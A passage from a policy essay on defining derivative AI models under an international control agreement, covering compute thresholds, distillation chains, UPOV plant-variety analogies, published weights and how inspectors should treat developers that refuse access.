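Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. The European guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model at a much lower threshold, when the modification uses a third of the original model's training compute. In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) put Cursor's share of that model's total compute at 85%, or nearly six times Moonshot's.

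Suppose a rule stopped treating a model as a derivative once its parent's share of the compute fell below 20%. Kimi's share is 25% for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5, so the rule would cover only Composer 2. Yet both models began with the same weights, and Composer 2.5 was trained more heavily. Cursor could therefore avoid the restriction by training a restricted model further. Mr Justice Mellor faced a comparable argument about Tang Gold and declined to give weight to the cost of developing it.

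For copies, the clearest place to end the chain is a new model trained from random weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models this way. Those models would not descend from Kimi's weights. But if Cursor trained them on Composer's answers, they would be students of a Kimi derivative, and the output test would apply.

A developer that has retrained a controlled model very heavily should still be able to apply for its release from the restrictions. The inspectorate could grant the release after testing whether the model still has the restricted ability. Until then, the model would still count as a derivative. A compute threshold would instead let a developer escape the restrictions without anyone examining the retrained model.

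Under UPOV's rule for long chains, if variety C comes from variety B, which comes from protected variety A, C counts as derived from A only if it meets the definition in relation to A. B's breeder gets no rights over C, because a derived variety can't itself be an initial variety. An AI agreement could likewise compare every model with the controlled one rather than with the model before it. A series of changes, each minor compared with the version before, would then not break the chain, and a harmless intermediate model would not become a new controlled model whose own relatives needed tracing.

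UPOV assumes that a variety can be predominantly derived from only one initial variety. If two controlled models were merged equally, neither would be the predominant parent, so an AI rule should compare a merged model with each parent separately.

The rule should stop earlier for chains of students, meaning models trained on another model's answers. It could cover the first student and modified copies of it, but cover a second student, trained on the first one's answers, only if the second student's developer had official notice that the first was a derivative. There is little evidence that tests can trace longer chains. Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models but found only 13 with three known ancestors, too few to test their method on such cases. Those chains also involved fine-tuning and similar changes, which leave stronger traces than distillation. Applying the rule to longer chains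 of students would therefore depend mostly on declarations.

Every chain should also end when the restriction on the controlled model ends. A plant breeder's rights over derived varieties lapse with the rights over the initial variety. Without this provision, a modified copy of Mythos or Fable could have stayed restricted after Lutnick withdrew the controls on the originals.

### Good-faith users and published parents

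Cursor had Moonshot's permission to use Kimi, which would settle a dispute about Moonshot's licence but wouldn't remove a restriction that came from Claude. Under UPOV's rules, someone selling variety C would need consent from A's breeder and from whoever held the rights in C, but not from B's breeder. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would require Cursor to get permission from a government or company it had never dealt with.

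Such a result is fair only after clear notice. Anthropic's accusation was public about four weeks before Composer 2 appeared, but a competitor's accusation shouldn't oblige every user of a model to withdraw it. Duties could begin when an inspectorate lists the model as a derivative, after hearing from the developer. Companies that had built on the model earlier would face no penalty for past use and, unless they had hidden its ancestry, would get a fixed period to replace it or apply for release.

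UPOV offers a gentler transition by letting countries that adopt its 1991 rules exempt derived varieties whose existence was already common knowledge when the new law took effect. A permanent exemption like this suits commercial rights better than security, because a published student model that could help attack banks would remain dangerous even if companies had adopted it innocently. The agreement could let existing users keep running such a model under supervision but forbid them to train it further or pass it on.

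Publishing a model's weights should not by itself end a chain. Otherwise a laboratory could copy a controlled model, release the weights and free everyone downstream, including itself, from the restrictions. An exemption for published weights should apply only if the controlled model's owner published them willingly and every other parent model is unrestricted. The notice rule would protect people who download a leaked or falsely labelled copy.

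If the controlled model's weights are already public, the parties cannot recall them under any definition. They can still regulate large training runs that start from those weights, commercial hosting and government purchases, all of which involve organisations that inspectors can find. Tracing every private copy would take up inspectors' time for little benefit. Where a closed-weight controlled model was built on a published base, the agreement should name the base and state that models descended only from it are unrestricted. Developers of those models could then cite this exemption when their models matched the controlled one.

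### When a party refuses access

A government may have honest reasons to refuse to let foreign examiners see a laboratory's weights. The weights could be worth billions of dollars, or the model could have military uses. But if refusal had no consequence, a government could keep any closed-weight model out of the copy tier.

After a broad screen, a developer's refusal to grant access should not count as proof of descent. In the earlier example, a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flagged 190 related pairs and about 2,000 unrelated ones. Suppose each pair involves a different closed-weight model, and that every developer of a true descendant refuses access, as do a tenth of the other developers. The inspectorate would then presume descent in about 390 cases and be wrong in just over half of them.

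Refusal should therefore lead to a presumption only when there is other evidence, such as access logs, a contradicted declaration or a much stricter black-box result. The inspectorate should first offer the accused developer less intrusive ways to answer. The developer could show its starting weights and early checkpoints to an examiner from a neutral country, or disclose a single matrix, since Zhang and Goldstein's test needs only one from each model. Methods that compare weights without disclosing them might eventually help too. If the developer rejected all of these, the inspectorate could treat the model as a derivative until the developer cooperated.

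The accuser must have the same duty. A white-box comparison also requires the controlled model's weights, and a claim based on query logs requires the logs. If the owner withholds them, the presumption should lapse, because otherwise a company could burden a rival with an allegation that nobody can check. The seed federation's slides for UPOV recommend that its members try conciliation or mediation first and go to binding arbitration if that fails. States might not accept binding rulings about models with military uses. If so, the other parties could still withhold chips, hosting or access to their own models from the laboratory concerned, as nuclear suppliers can stop transfers to a country that breaks its commitments.
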